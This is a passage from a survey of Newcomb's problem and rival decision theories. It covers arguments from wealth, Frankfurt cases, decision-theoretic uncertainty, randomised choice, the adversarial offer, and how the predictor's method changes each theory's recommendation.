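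James Joyce gives the same reply in a conversation between Rachel, who took the extra $1,000, and Irene, who refused it and is rich. Rachel says that she is the type who takes the money, that the predictor knew this, and that $1,000 was therefore the most she was going to get. She admits that she wishes she were Irene's type, because she wants the options Irene had, but she does not endorse Irene's refusal.

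Yudkowsky quotes this exchange in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* and rejects it. He agrees that missing out on a reward for having a particular gene, or for always picking the last option in alphabetical order, would not make anyone irrational. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasoning. Yudkowsky holds that a rational agent should never envy another person's mere choice, because she could have made the same one.

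Whether Rachel "could simply have made the same choice" and got Irene's money depends on the sense of "could". She could have taken only one box in the causal sense, but it would have been empty, whereas in the logical sense it would have been full if she had taken only that box. Yudkowsky's principle about envy therefore counts against Rachel only if we already use the logical sense.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), gives a fuller version of the causalist reply. One version of the argument from wealth starts from the premise that a choice is rational if and only if it maximises expected return. Wells objects that this premise assumes what the argument is meant to prove, because an option's expected return is its value according to EDT. He thinks it is better to treat the argument as an inference to the best explanation, on which one-boxers are richer because they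 choose rationally. He then describes a case called Bluecomb, which has the same boxes as Newcomb's problem, but a reliable observer fills the opaque one if and only if she judges that the agent has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and makes $1,000,000 each time. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and makes $1,000. Blue is much richer, but nobody would say that Blue chooses better, since Blue forgoes $1,000 every month and is rich because of the observer's policy.

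Wells says that Newcomb's problem has the same structure if the predictor works from a brain scan. One-boxers tend to have some neural property, and the predictor puts money in the box for people who have it.

Bluecomb shows that one agent can end up richer than another without being more rational, but it doesn't show that Newcomb's problem is relevantly similar. If Green's decision procedure returned "one box", Green's eyes would still be green and the box would still be empty, so two-boxing is better in the logical sense too. Wells himself notes that followers of EDT take both boxes in Bluecomb, because they know their own eye colour. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast tracks the choice itself rather than eye colour, and the two sides disagree about what that implies.

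Lewis was more cautious than many who have used his reply. He hoped to find neutral ground by showing that, whatever rationality turns out to be, a good enough predictor could make irrational people rich. He tried to imagine a predictor who leaves the million for anyone it expects to make the choice that is irrational according to EDT. The agent knows this policy and trusts the predictor. Let a be her confidence that the million is there given that she takes one box, and b her confidence given that she takes both. By EDT, one box is better when a exceeds b + 0.001. There are three possibilities:

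- If a is greater than b + 0.001, two-boxing is irrational by EDT. The predictor then leaves the million for two-boxers, so a is near 0 and b is near 1, which contradicts the assumption.
- If a is less than b + 0.001, one-boxing is irrational. The predictor leaves the million for one-boxers, so a is near 1 and b is near 0, which is also a contradiction.
- If a equals b + 0.001, neither choice is irrational. The predictor never leaves a million, so a and b are both 0, and a does not equal b + 0.001.

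No such predictor is possible, because once the agent expects a large reward to accompany a choice, that choice is rational according to EDT. One-boxers can therefore consistently hold that rational people foreseeably end up richer in problems like these, and two-boxers can consistently deny it. Lewis, though a committed two-boxer, called the result a "standoff".

### Frankfurt cases and the chance of a million

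Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, challenges the claim that two-boxers had no opportunity to get the million, borrowing from a debate about free will. In 1969, Harry Frankfurt attacked the principle that people are responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt imagined that a man called Black is secretly ready to make Jones do what Black wants, but never needs to intervene because Jones does it anyway. Jones seems responsible even though he had no alternative.

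Ahmed builds a Newcomb problem from such a case in four steps. Jones has two buttons, M and O. His brain always shows a certain pattern shortly before he chooses M, and Black has implanted a chip that detects this pattern.

1. The buttons record votes in the 2008 American presidential election, M for McCain and O for Obama. If the chip detects the pattern, Black makes Jones choose O. The pattern never appears, and Jones presses O of his own accord. People who accept Frankfurt's reasoning say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.
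2. The chip only records the pattern, and Black cannot interfere. Jones has an opportunity to press M, if anyone ever has an opportunity to do something they don't do.
3. If the chip detects the pattern, Black leaves Jones alone but reprograms the machine so that both buttons record a vote for Obama. Jones has an opportunity to press M but none to record a vote for McCain.
4. The machine now pays money. O pays $1,000 and M pays nothing, but if the chip detects the pattern, Black reprograms the machine so that either button also pays $1,000,000. Jones knows all this. The pattern never appears, and he presses O and gets $1,000.

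The version with money is a Newcomb problem in which pressing M corresponds to taking one box and pressing O to taking both. By the time Jones chooses, the pattern has either appeared or not, so pressing O causes him to be $1,000 richer. Yet everyone who presses M gets $1,000,000. Ahmed argues that if Black removed Jones's opportunity to vote for McCain, he also removed any opportunity to press M without getting the million. Jones still has the opportunity to press M. If he can press M, and cannot press it without getting the million, then he can get the million.

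One might object that Jones could not press M at all, since his brain never showed the pattern. Ahmed's two main replies are that a person's own brain state, unlike interference from someone else, may not take away an opportunity, and that Jones could have waited and pressed M later. The chip also doesn't have to be perfect. A prisoner behind a combination lock with 100 million settings might guess the combination, but he has no more real opportunity to leave than a prisoner behind a padlock.

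A causal decision theorist has a better objection. The pattern had not appeared when Jones chose, so in the causal sense he could have pressed M and got nothing, and he had no opportunity to get the million. Ahmed concedes this but points out that the pattern was also absent in the original voting case, so there too Jones could have voted for McCain in the causal sense. Anyone who relies on the causal sense to defend two-boxers must reject the usual verdict on that Frankfurt case.

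Ahmed claims to have established only this conditional. It is awkward for two-boxers who accept Frankfurt's reasoning, but not for those who already doubt it. Ahmed also suggests how to describe the other kind of opportunity, which seems to rest on the backtracking conditional that if Jones had pressed M, the pattern would have been present. In Newcomb's problem with a correct predictor, this kind of opportunity gives the same alternatives as the logical sense of "could", though it doesn't require the pattern to be a computation of Jones's choice. The dispute about opportunity is therefore largely the same as the dispute about "could".

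Ahmed then asks whether Jones is excused if he could not have done better in the causal sense. Suppose Black waits until Jones has decided, and would force him to press O if he had decided on M. Jones could not have voted for McCain even in the causal sense, but he still seems responsible for his wholehearted vote for Obama. Ahmed also considers the philosopher William MacAskill's version of Newcomb's problem, in which the opaque box may hold the means to save a million terminally ill children and the other holds a stick of gum. Ahmed is inclined to blame anyone who takes both boxes. He calls this only a sketch of an argument. He also notes that Jones doesn't know he lacks an alternative, whereas a two-boxer may know it, and that this difference may matter.

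### Cases where followers of EDT end up poorer

If wealth were a reliable test of decision theories, followers of the same theory should end up richer in every fair comparison. Wells tries to construct a fair comparison in which followers of EDT end up poorer. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent must take the box, but she can either take it free or pointlessly pay $3,000 for it. A perfect predictor has already forecast which she will do and set a light. It turned the light on if the box holds the cheque and it predicted that she would take the box free. It left the light off if the box holds the bill and it predicted that she would pay. In the other two cases, it tossed a coin to set the light. Before choosing, she may look at the light or pay $2,000 not to see it.

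Suppose she follows EDT and sees the light on. If she pays for the box, it must contain the cheque, so she expects to gain $3,000. If she takes it free, there is a one-third chance of the bill, and she expects to gain $2,667. So she pays. If the light is off, she expects to lose $3,667 if she pays and $4,000 if she takes the box free, so she pays again. But the coin determined what is in the box, so someone who always pays loses $2,000 on average. She can foresee this, so she spends $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box free, losing $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks, takes the box free whatever she sees, and gains $1,000 on average. Wells concludes that this is a sound version of "Why ain'cha rich?", because the coin gives everyone the same chance of the cheque.

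Ahmed (2020), in *Equal opportunities in Newcomb's problem and elsewhere*, replies that Wells has not described any decision problem in which his claim holds. He finds four possible problems in the example, and followers of EDT do at least as well in each. He also offers his own case in which followers of CDT do worse despite having equal opportunities. According to Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, part of Ahmed's complaint is that the two agents face different situations at the start, because each knows which theory she will follow later. Weatherson answers that this is equally true in Newcomb's problem, where a one-boxer expects a full box and a two-boxer expects an empty one. If such a difference makes the comparison unfair, one-boxers can't appeal to their greater wealth there either.

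Weatherson also provides a case designed to avoid the complaint. A Chooser sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". A Demon, who has not seen the coin but is excellent at predicting the Chooser's strategy, then guesses how it landed. The Demon wants to guess correctly. If the announcement gives it no information, or surprises it, it tosses a coin of its own. The Chooser's payoffs are:

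| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone announces "Up". After tails, a Chooser who follows EDT compares two cases in which the Demon has predicted her correctly. If she always announces "Up", the Demon has to guess at random, so "Up" is worth 34, the average of 40 and 28. If she announces "Down" after tails, the Demon knows the coin landed tails, and she gets 44. She chooses "Down" and averages 42 over the whole game.

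Causal decision theorists disagree about this choice because which announcement is better depends on what the Demon has predicted. On Gallow's version, we add up each announcement's values under the two possible predictions. "Up" is worth 34 if the Demon predicted it and 40 if it did not, for a total of 74, while "Down" totals 66. A follower of Gallow's theory therefore always announces "Up", the Demon always guesses at random, and she averages 127.

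Followers of EDT would earn more if the payoff of 400 were any positive amount below 60, so Weatherson doesn't conclude that Gallow's theory is better. That payoff comes up only after heads, where the theories agree, so it is irrelevant to the choice on which they differ. He concludes that defenders of EDT cannot coherently appeal to wealth against CDT. He leaves open whether followers of FDT can, since they already judge a decision by how good it would have been to adopt it from the start. But the appeal to wealth gives no independent reason to start judging decisions that way.

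### Choosing without knowing which theory is right

Leong later added a note to his post withdrawing its main conclusion. He no longer thinks the Prediction Problem helps determine which decision theory is better, and now considers it useful only for showing why we should care about uncertainty between theories.

If you give CDT a credence of 90 per cent and the logical sense the other 10, you lose nothing by pulling the left lever, because CDT makes you indifferent and the logical sense gives you a reason to prefer it. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues describe a case with the same structure, using EDT as the rival to CDT. It is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the visible box is empty. With a 99 per cent reliable predictor, taking one box is worth $990,000 by EDT and taking both is worth $10,000, while by CDT they are worth the same. The paper also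 reverses the case by putting $980,000 in the visible box, so that EDT makes you indifferent and CDT favours taking both boxes. It seems sensible to take one box in the first case and both in the second, but a follower of either theory alone would be indifferent in one of them.

In ordinary Newcomb cases, each theory favours a different choice, so we have to weigh them. Let c be your credence in CDT, and give the rest to a theory that uses the logical sense. With a correct predictor, two-boxing is better by $1,000 in the causal sense, and one-boxing is better by $999,000 in the logical sense. If we weight each difference by your credence in the theory, the overall advantage of one-boxing is

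(1 − c) × 999,000 − c × 1,000 = 999,000 − 1,000,000c

This is positive if c is below 0.999, so someone who is 99 per cent confident in CDT should take one box, which comes out $9,000 ahead.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. If the visible box held $500,000, the wrong choice would lose you $500,000 under either theory, and you should take one box only if your credence in CDT was below one half. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, even argues that accounting for uncertainty about decision theories provides new arguments for preferring the causal approach.

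MacAskill and colleagues think the stakes usually favour EDT for altruists. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the visible box holds one dose of a life-saving cure and the opaque box holds ten or none. If the predictor is correct, nine lives are at stake under EDT and one under CDT, so the threshold is 0.9. Now suppose that a thousand people like you, far away, face the same problem and decide as you do. Under EDT, your taking one box is evidence that 9,000 more people will live. Under CDT, your choice still affects only one life, because you have no influence on what the distant people choose. The threshold rises to about 0.9999. They say the argument also applies to uncertainty between CDT and FDT.

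A case from MacAskill and colleagues suggests why we should weigh the theories instead of acting on the correct one. In it, a book from the year 10,000 reveals the correct decision theory, and you can read it for $5 before choosing between the doses. By CDT, paying $5 and then taking both boxes is worse than taking both without paying, and by EDT, paying $5 and then taking one box is worse than taking one without paying. But refusing to spend $5 seems reckless when so many lives are at stake.

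They admit that weighing theories has problems of its own. You need a further theory of how to weigh them, and you may be uncertain about that one too, which could lead to an infinite regress. Someone might instead follow a rule called My Favourite Theory and act on whichever theory she finds most credible. It is also unclear what kind of "ought" is involved, since CDT and EDT are already meant to be theories of what an agent rationally ought to do.

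The threshold of 0.999 also relies on comparing $1,000 of advantage under one theory with $999,000 under another. Such comparisons are notoriously difficult in ethics. If you are torn between a theory that counts lives and one that forbids killing, neither specifies how many lives matter as much as one broken prohibition. MacAskill and colleagues think decision theories are easier to compare, because CDT and EDT assign the same values to outcomes and differ only in the probabilities they multiply those values by.

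One objection is that this choice of scale unfairly favours EDT. Suppose we compared total and average utilitarianism by making them agree about a world with one inhabitant. In a world of a billion people, an extra unit of welfare for everyone would then matter a billion times more on the total view than on the average view, so the total view would almost always prevail. MacAskill and colleagues answer that their scale sometimes favours CDT. Suppose you have an evil twin whose choices match yours and who gives his winnings, half the size of yours, to a cause that undoes your good work. The twin's presence halves the stakes under EDT but leaves them unchanged under CDT.

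This answers the charge of bias, but a two-boxer can still resist the comparison. Agreeing on what a dollar is worth doesn't commit her to treating the $999,000 as a stake, since in her view the choice never put it at risk. She might instead put the two theories on an equal scale by counting each one's preferred choice as one unit better than the alternative. The advantage of one-boxing would then be (1 − c) − c, and she should take both boxes if c, her credence in CDT, was above one half. In the Prediction Problem, changing the scale doesn't change which lever she should pull, because the causal advantage of either lever is zero on any scale. An agent who gives the logical sense any weight should therefore pull the left one.

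## How the predictor's accuracy and method change the answer

Most of the calculations so far treated the predictor's accuracy as fixed, for example at 95 per cent, but an agent may be able to change it. If she leaves her choice to a device whose result nobody can foresee, the predictor can know at most how likely she is to take one box. Whether she gains depends on what the predictor does with that probability.

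### Choosing by coin

The player in *Cheating Omega*, a forum post, decides in advance to toss two quantum coins when she meets the boxes, and to take both boxes if both coins land tails and one box otherwise. The predictor can know her plan but not how the coins will land, so its best forecast is "one box", and it fills the opaque box. She gets $1,000,000 on three of the four results and $1,001,000 on the other, an average of $1,000,250. Any unpredictable source of randomness would work in place of the quantum coins, but a computer's pseudorandom numbers would not, because a good enough predictor could reproduce them.

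Let x be the probability that she takes one box. She collects the visible $1,000 only when she takes both, so her average payoff is

1,000,000 × P(opaque box full) + 1,000 × (1 − x)

To find the missing probability, we need to know the predictor's rule for filling the box.

| The predictor fills the box | Average payoff | Best x |
|---|---|---|
| whenever x is above one half | 1,000,000 + 1,000(1 − x) for x above one half, otherwise 1,000(1 − x) | just above one half, for almost $1,000,500 |
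| with probability x | 1,000 + 999,000x | 1, for $1,000,000 |
| only if she takes one box without randomising (Nozick's rule) | 1,000,000 for x = 1, otherwise 1,000(1 − x) | 1, for $1,000,000 |

Strictly, there is no best x if the predictor predicts whichever choice is more likely. For any x above one half, a slightly smaller one pays slightly more, but at exactly one half the box is empty and the average drops to $500. If the predictor instead fills the box only when x is above some threshold t, the player can gain at most 1,000(1 − t) dollars by randomising. One commenter suggested a threshold of 99.95 per cent, which would limit her gain to less than 50 cents.

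Another commenter proposed removing money from the box in proportion to the chance of two-boxing. If x is the chance of one-boxing, the box then holds 1,000,000x dollars, and the average payoff is the same as if the predictor filled it with probability x. The average is also the same if the predictor somehow foresees how the coins land, since the player then gets $1,000,000 with probability x and $1,000 otherwise. Leslie (1991) describes a predictor like this. His player has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, often choosing as randomly as he could, and the predictor has been right every time.

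Several commenters complained that the coins change the problem, and they do in one respect, because they make the predictor less accurate. It is right only 75 per cent of the time against the two-coin plan, and its accuracy falls towards 50 per cent as x approaches one half. We therefore can't assume both that the predictor is nearly always right and that agents can profit from coin tosses it can't foresee. Nozick's rule avoids this conflict by removing the incentive to toss a coin.

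*Cheating Omega* also considers a fallible predictor, which forecasts the more likely choice but then reverses its forecast 1 per cent of the time. The two-coin plan averages $990,250 and one-boxing averages $990,000, so the gain is still $250. The post concludes that the predictor's accuracy no longer matters, because even against random guesses two-boxing would be only $500 better than one-boxing, and randomising can gain up to the same amount. The $500 figure is a mistake, since two-boxing averages $501,000 against random guesses and one-boxing averages $500,000. Two-boxing is therefore $1,000 better and beats any randomised choice in that case. If the predictor keeps its forecast with probability a, one-boxing with a probability just above one half averages almost 1,000,000a + 500, and two-boxing averages 1,001,000 − 1,000,000a. Randomising is better only if a exceeds 0.50025.

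All these calculations let the contents of the box vary with x. In the causal sense of "could", they don't vary once the predictor has acted. Let q be the agent's confidence that the opaque box is full. Then

U(x) = 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − x)

This is highest at x = 0 whatever q is, so CDT recommends taking both boxes under every rule in the table. A follower of CDT who had planned to toss the coins would abandon the plan when she reached the boxes. If she could bind herself to a value of x before the forecast, her choice would affect what the boxes contain, so she would use the table. Under the logical sense of "could", she uses the table both before the forecast and at the boxes, provided that the predictor's estimate of x depends on her decision procedure.

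### The adversarial offer

A predictor can also exploit an agent. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a problem in which a follower of CDT chooses to lose money even though she could keep what she has. Newcomb's problem doesn't qualify, because even two-boxers gain money.

In their *adversarial offer*, a seller has two boxes, which we can call red and blue, and charges $1 for either. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what she would do and put $3 in each box that he expected her not to buy. Both of them believe that his prediction is right with probability 0.75, and she has no randomising device that he can't predict. Her net payoffs are:

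| | Forecast: red | Forecast: blue | Forecast: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy red | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy blue | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Suppose the buyer follows CDT. Let r, b and n be her probabilities, before she chooses, that the seller forecast red, blue and neither. The red box is full with probability b + n, and the blue box with probability r + n. These probabilities add up to 1 + n, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Buying the corresponding box has an expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Declining is worth $0, so she buys a box.

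Whichever box the buyer chooses contains $3 only if the seller predicted her choice wrongly, which happens 25% of the time. Since a box costs $1, she loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1). EDT recommends buying neither box, and so does FDT if the prediction depends on her decision procedure.

This is a stronger objection to CDT than the fact that one-boxers end up richer. The causal and logical senses give different answers about what a two-boxer would have got by taking one box, but in both senses a buyer who declined would have kept her dollar. A causalist can still say that declining was not her best alternative, because the other box was probably full. This defence is uncomfortable because it would apply equally if she had bought the other box. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that as soon as she has paid, she agrees with the seller that her box is worth 75 cents, and she could have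 foreseen this change of mind.

Because expected value is part of the dispute, Oesterheld and Conitzer also construct a case in which a buyer who follows CDT is certain to lose money. The seller makes his prediction on Sunday and will present the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday he offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer predicts her choice on Tuesday as she would any other future event. She expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so she pays the $0.20. She could have kept all her money by refusing both offers. She would also pay if she followed EDT on Monday but expected to follow CDT on Tuesday, so the mistake seems to be the purchase on Tuesday.

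### Replies from causal decision theorists

The calculation used the buyer's probabilities before she deliberated. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, requires instead that an option maximise expected utility given her beliefs when she chooses. If she settles on the red box, she should be at least 75 per cent confident that the blue box is full. Buying blue is then worth at least $1.25, so she should switch. Likewise, if she settles on blue, she should switch to red. If she settles on neither, both boxes are probably full and she should buy one. Schwarz concludes that she should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how her indecision will end, the buyer profits on average, has no reason to pay the $0.20, and does better than a follower of EDT.

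If the seller can foresee what the buyer will end up doing, no choice is stable, and neither is any state of indecision. Schwarz thinks buying neither box is still intuitively better than buying one, but could also understand the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids anything here. Oesterheld and Conitzer likewise observe that no option is *ratifiable*, meaning best given the knowledge that one will take it. They want a theory that also advises predictable agents. Schwarz's reply shows that a causal decision theorist need not recommend buying, but it doesn't provide a causal reason to decline. The case Oesterheld and Conitzer described is the one where the seller foresees the result.

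If the buyer tosses a fair coin to choose a box, the seller can predict her choice no better than chance, and she gains $0.50 on average if he has left one box empty. But CDT never gives her a positive reason to toss the coin, because in the causal sense the value of tossing it is just the average of the values of the two boxes. CDT allows the toss only if she is indifferent between them, and a buyer who breaks ties alphabetically also follows CDT but loses money. Adding one cent to the red box in every case may remove the indifference.

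The seller could also deter her from using the coin by leaving both boxes empty, as Nozick's predictor does, if he predicts that she will toss one. But Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a buyer who thinks he expects a coin toss will think both boxes are empty and keep her dollar. So they describe a seller who watches her and empties the boxes if he sees her randomise. Tossing the coin now causes the money to disappear, so CDT tells her not to toss it, and she buys a box as before. This seller has to interfere after she has begun to choose, which Newcomb's predictor never does, but Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to find such interference less realistic than prediction.

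The seller can still profit if, as a causalist might instead object, nobody could predict her with 75 per cent accuracy. If he is right with probability a, he profits on average from any prize of less than 1/(1 − a) dollars, while CDT recommends buying whenever the prize is more than $2. When a is 0.75, any prize between $2 and $4 meets both conditions. When a is 0.51, the prize must be between $2 and about $2.04, which yields a small average profit per sale. Many people are predictable to that degree even when it is to their disadvantage. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program for playing rock-paper-scissors that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61 per cent more often than it lost. A deterministic program is perfectly predictable to a seller who has read its code. A causalist could insist that such a program cannot really be following CDT,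 but that would mean CDT makes no recommendations for such programs.

The post *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* goes too far in concluding that a follower of CDT can't believe in a reliable predictor of herself, however often she watches one succeed. On Monday, the buyer trusts the seller's accuracy enough to pay $0.20 because of it. She ignores that accuracy only when she compares Tuesday's options.

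No agent can do well in some problems, and losing money in one of those would not count against CDT. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, gives an example with n opaque boxes, one of which contains a reward. A predictor who knows the agent's probabilities for her choice puts the reward in the first box that she is at most 1/n likely to take. By her own estimate, she has at least a 1 − 1/n chance of missing the reward, whatever procedure she uses. The adversarial offer is different because every buyer can avoid the loss by declining.

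Oesterheld and Conitzer call the offer a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT. A causalist can accept this and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. No option dominates the others in the adversarial offer, so she can keep the dominance principle and change how she handles uncertainty. One proposal they consider gives her several probability distributions and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Under its worst distribution, each box is likely to be empty, so she buys neither, but she still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Another proposal is that on Tuesday she follow whatever plan she would have committed to on Monday. That avoids the certain loss of $0.20, but it makes no difference when the seller presents the boxes without any earlier offer.

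### Prediction by mark and by simulation

Suppose two predictors are each right 99.9 per cent of the time but use different methods. One might test people for a gene that correlates with two-boxing, while the other might run a copy of the agent's decision procedure.

| How the predictor works | CDT | EDT | Logical sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| tests for the gene, and the agent doesn't know if she has it | both boxes | one box | both boxes |
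| tests for the gene, and the agent knows if she has it | both boxes | both boxes | both boxes |
| runs the agent's decision procedure | both boxes | one box | one box |

Like the lesion in the smoking case, the gene doesn't compute her decision, so only the predictor that runs her decision procedure creates logical dependence. EDT's recommendation changes to taking both boxes once she knows the result of the gene test, provided that her choice gives no further evidence about the contents. The same change occurred with eye colour in Bluecomb.

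MacAskill uses this difference against FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. The predictor might look only at nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English both. It might instead know how the agent behaved in the past, or have painted the visible box her favourite colour. None of these methods involves running her algorithm, so FDT recommends two-boxing, although the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a reason for adopting FDT. Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that defenders could accept this result, but MacAskill answers that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor ran a simulation. His reply is fair against anyone drawn to one-boxing by the predictor's record alone, but it has less force against someone who takes one box because her choice and the forecast come from the same computation.

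MacAskill also objects that there is no sharp line between a mark and a predictor. We could imagine a brain lesion that fills the box by some physical mechanism, and then make the mechanism gradually more complicated until it amounts to an agent who reads the lesion and forecasts the choice. At some point a tiny change would switch FDT's advice. We can see how serious this is by letting the dependence vary by degrees. Suppose the predictor runs the agent's procedure with probability s, and otherwise goes by a mark that her output doesn't affect. In the logical sense, one-boxing is then better by

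1,000,000s − 1,000

This changes smoothly with s, and the advice switches when s is 0.001. At that value, if the mark is no better than a coin toss, the predictor is right with probability s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.5005, the familiar threshold. A small change can reverse the advice only where the options are almost equally good. MacAskill's series of mechanisms is still a problem if there is no fact about how much any of them depends on the agent's output.

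MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might display a minus sign wherever ours has none, and none where ours has one. Whether the two calculators run the same algorithm depends on what the sign means abroad, and in his view nothing in the machines settles this. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* avoids the question by counting two processes as equivalent if relabelling their inputs and outputs makes them match, so the two calculators match whatever the sign means. The agent uses such a match only if she can find it, confirm it and gain from it, and otherwise she follows CDT. One drawback is that two agents in the same situation may rightly choose differently because one is better at finding matches. Another is that the post relies on human judgement to decide which matches are real.

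What that version of FDT recommends depends on how the predictor works and what the agent can detect, and it doesn't favor one-boxing more firmly as agents and predictors become more sophisticated. The agent takes both boxes if the predictor relies on her nationality, which is fixed. She usually takes both against a shrewd human judge of character too, and the judge foresees this. She takes one box if the predictor runs a full simulation of her. But if she is clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation, she can take one box there and both in reality, and get $1,001,000.

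A perfect record doesn't require an ability to predict. At the end of *Cheating Omega*, the being with the boxes claims that it forecasts every choice by tossing a quantum coin and destroys the universe whenever the forecast is wrong, so survivors would find no mistakes in its record. CDT recommends taking one box here, because the choice causally affects whether the universe survives. Each option carries a 50 per cent chance of destruction, but an agent who survives gets $1,000,000 with one box and $1,000 with both.

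### What the predictor knows beyond the agent

Hoang calculates when the agent's choice is evidence about whether the opaque box is full. The predictor shares the agent's prior beliefs and has all of her information, and perhaps more. It calculates a probability w that she will take one box, then fills the opaque box with probability w. She doesn't know w. Let p be her own probability that she will take one box, and let σ² be her variance for w, which measures how far she expects the predictor's estimate to differ from hers. Hoang assumes that p is neither 0 nor 1, arguing that the part of an agent that forms beliefs can't be certain what the part that decides will do.

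If she learned w she would adopt it as her own probability, because it rests on everything she knows and more. The average of w must therefore be p. Given any particular w, taking one box and finding the box full are independent events, each with probability w. The probability of both is the average of w², which is p² + σ². Dividing by p gives the first of these results, and a similar argument gives the other:

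P(full | one box) = p + σ²/p

P(full | both boxes) = p − σ²/(1 − p)

The difference between them is σ²/(p(1 − p)). Let r be the sum in the visible box and R the sum that may be in the opaque one. One-boxing is at least as good if and only if

r/R ≤ σ²/(p(1 − p))

With the usual sums, r/R is 0.001. Suppose the agent thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, and that the predictor's extra information has moved its estimate to either 0.4 or 0.6. Then σ² is 0.01 and the right-hand side is 0.04. One-boxing is worth $520,000 and two-boxing $481,000. If she expects the predictor to be almost certain of one choice or the other, the right-hand side approaches 1, and one-boxing is better for almost any r smaller than R.

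If the predictor knows nothing that she doesn't, σ² is zero and she should take both boxes. The predictor may still be very accurate. Suppose she and the predictor both give one-boxing a probability of 0.99, and the predictor fills the box 99 per cent of the time. Its predictions are then correct about 98 per cent of the time, but the box is equally likely to be full whichever choice she makes. One-boxing is therefore worth $990,000 on average and two-boxing $991,000. Lewis's threshold gives the same answer, because the predictor is correct for 99 per cent of one-boxers but only 1 per cent of two-boxers, and the average of 50 per cent is just below the threshold.

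Hoang calls these comparisons counterfactual, but they use ordinary conditional probabilities, so the theorem describes what EDT recommends. The theorem doesn't distinguish between a simulation and a gene test whose result the agent hasn't seen. Either can give the predictor information the agent lacks, and both raise σ² in the same way. To apply the logical sense of "could", we also have to know how the predictor reached its estimate.

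### Wolpert and Benford's two games

In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), Wolpert and Benford argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are solving different games. They call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist, and describe each game by what the player and the predictor each control. Benford, who had worked with Newcomb, reports that Newcomb would take only the opaque box.

In both games, the player fixes the probability of each choice. In Fearful's game, the predictor fixes how likely each forecast is given each choice. If the predictor is always right, the player should take one box with certainty and collect $1,000,000. In Realist's game, the predictor fixes the probability of each forecast, and the player's probabilities must be the same whatever the forecast was. The player should then take both boxes with certainty, since that adds $1,000 under either forecast.

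Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once. Suppose the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time about each kind of choice, and the player takes one box with probability 0.75. She then takes one box about 96 per cent of the time when the forecast is "one box", but only 25 per cent of the time when it is "both boxes". Her choice therefore varies with the forecast, which is not allowed in Realist's game. The same conflict arises at any accuracy above one half, unless she is certain to make one of the choices. A player who chooses independently of the forecast, as the player with the quantum coins does, necessarily lowers the predictor's accuracy.

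Wolpert and Benford conclude that the stipulation of perfect accuracy is irrelevant to whether the games conflict. Accuracy still affects what Fearful should do, because below 0.5005 she would earn more by taking both boxes. They also point out that their analysis does not depend on the order of events. The "predictor" could act after the choice, or even watch it, and Realist would then be assuming that she can hide her choice completely.

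In their view, Newcomb's question has exactly one answer, but only once the game is specified. A causal decision theorist has good reason to reject this, because Realist doesn't represent her position. Realist requires the forecast to be probabilistically independent of the choice, while CDT requires only causal independence. A two-boxer can therefore accept that the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time about each kind of chooser, and still take both boxes.

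## Optimal actions and optimal policies

In Newcomb's original problem, the agent sees nothing that bears on the forecast before she chooses, so her policy is a single answer. In Leong's version, the second box is transparent too, so she sees either the million or an empty box before choosing, and her policy has to cover both observations. The best action at each decision point can then differ from what the best policy prescribes there.

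### Four policies and three filling rules

We first need a new rule for filling the box, because "fill it if and only if the agent will take one box" no longer works for every agent. If an agent would take both boxes on seeing the million but only one on seeing an empty box, the predictor's forecast is wrong whether or not it fills the box. For an agent who does the reverse, either forecast would come true, so the rule doesn't determine which one to make.

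MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, trace the trouble to a loop. The forecast depends on the action, and the action depends on the forecast, because the agent can see what the predictor did. Some philosophers remove the loop by banning the awkward policies. MacDermott and his co-authors instead let the forecast depend on the agent's policy, so that the predictor works out what she would do on seeing a particular thing, whether or not she ever sees it. There are three natural rules of this kind:

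- **Full rule:** the predictor fills the box if and only if she would take one box on seeing it full.
- **Empty rule:** the predictor fills the box if and only if she would take one box on seeing it empty.
- **Strict rule:** the predictor fills the box if and only if she would take one box whatever she sees.

With a predictor who never errs, the four deterministic policies earn these amounts:

| On seeing it full | On seeing it empty | Full rule | Empty rule | Strict rule |
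|---|---|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| one box | both boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| both boxes | one box | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| both boxes | both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

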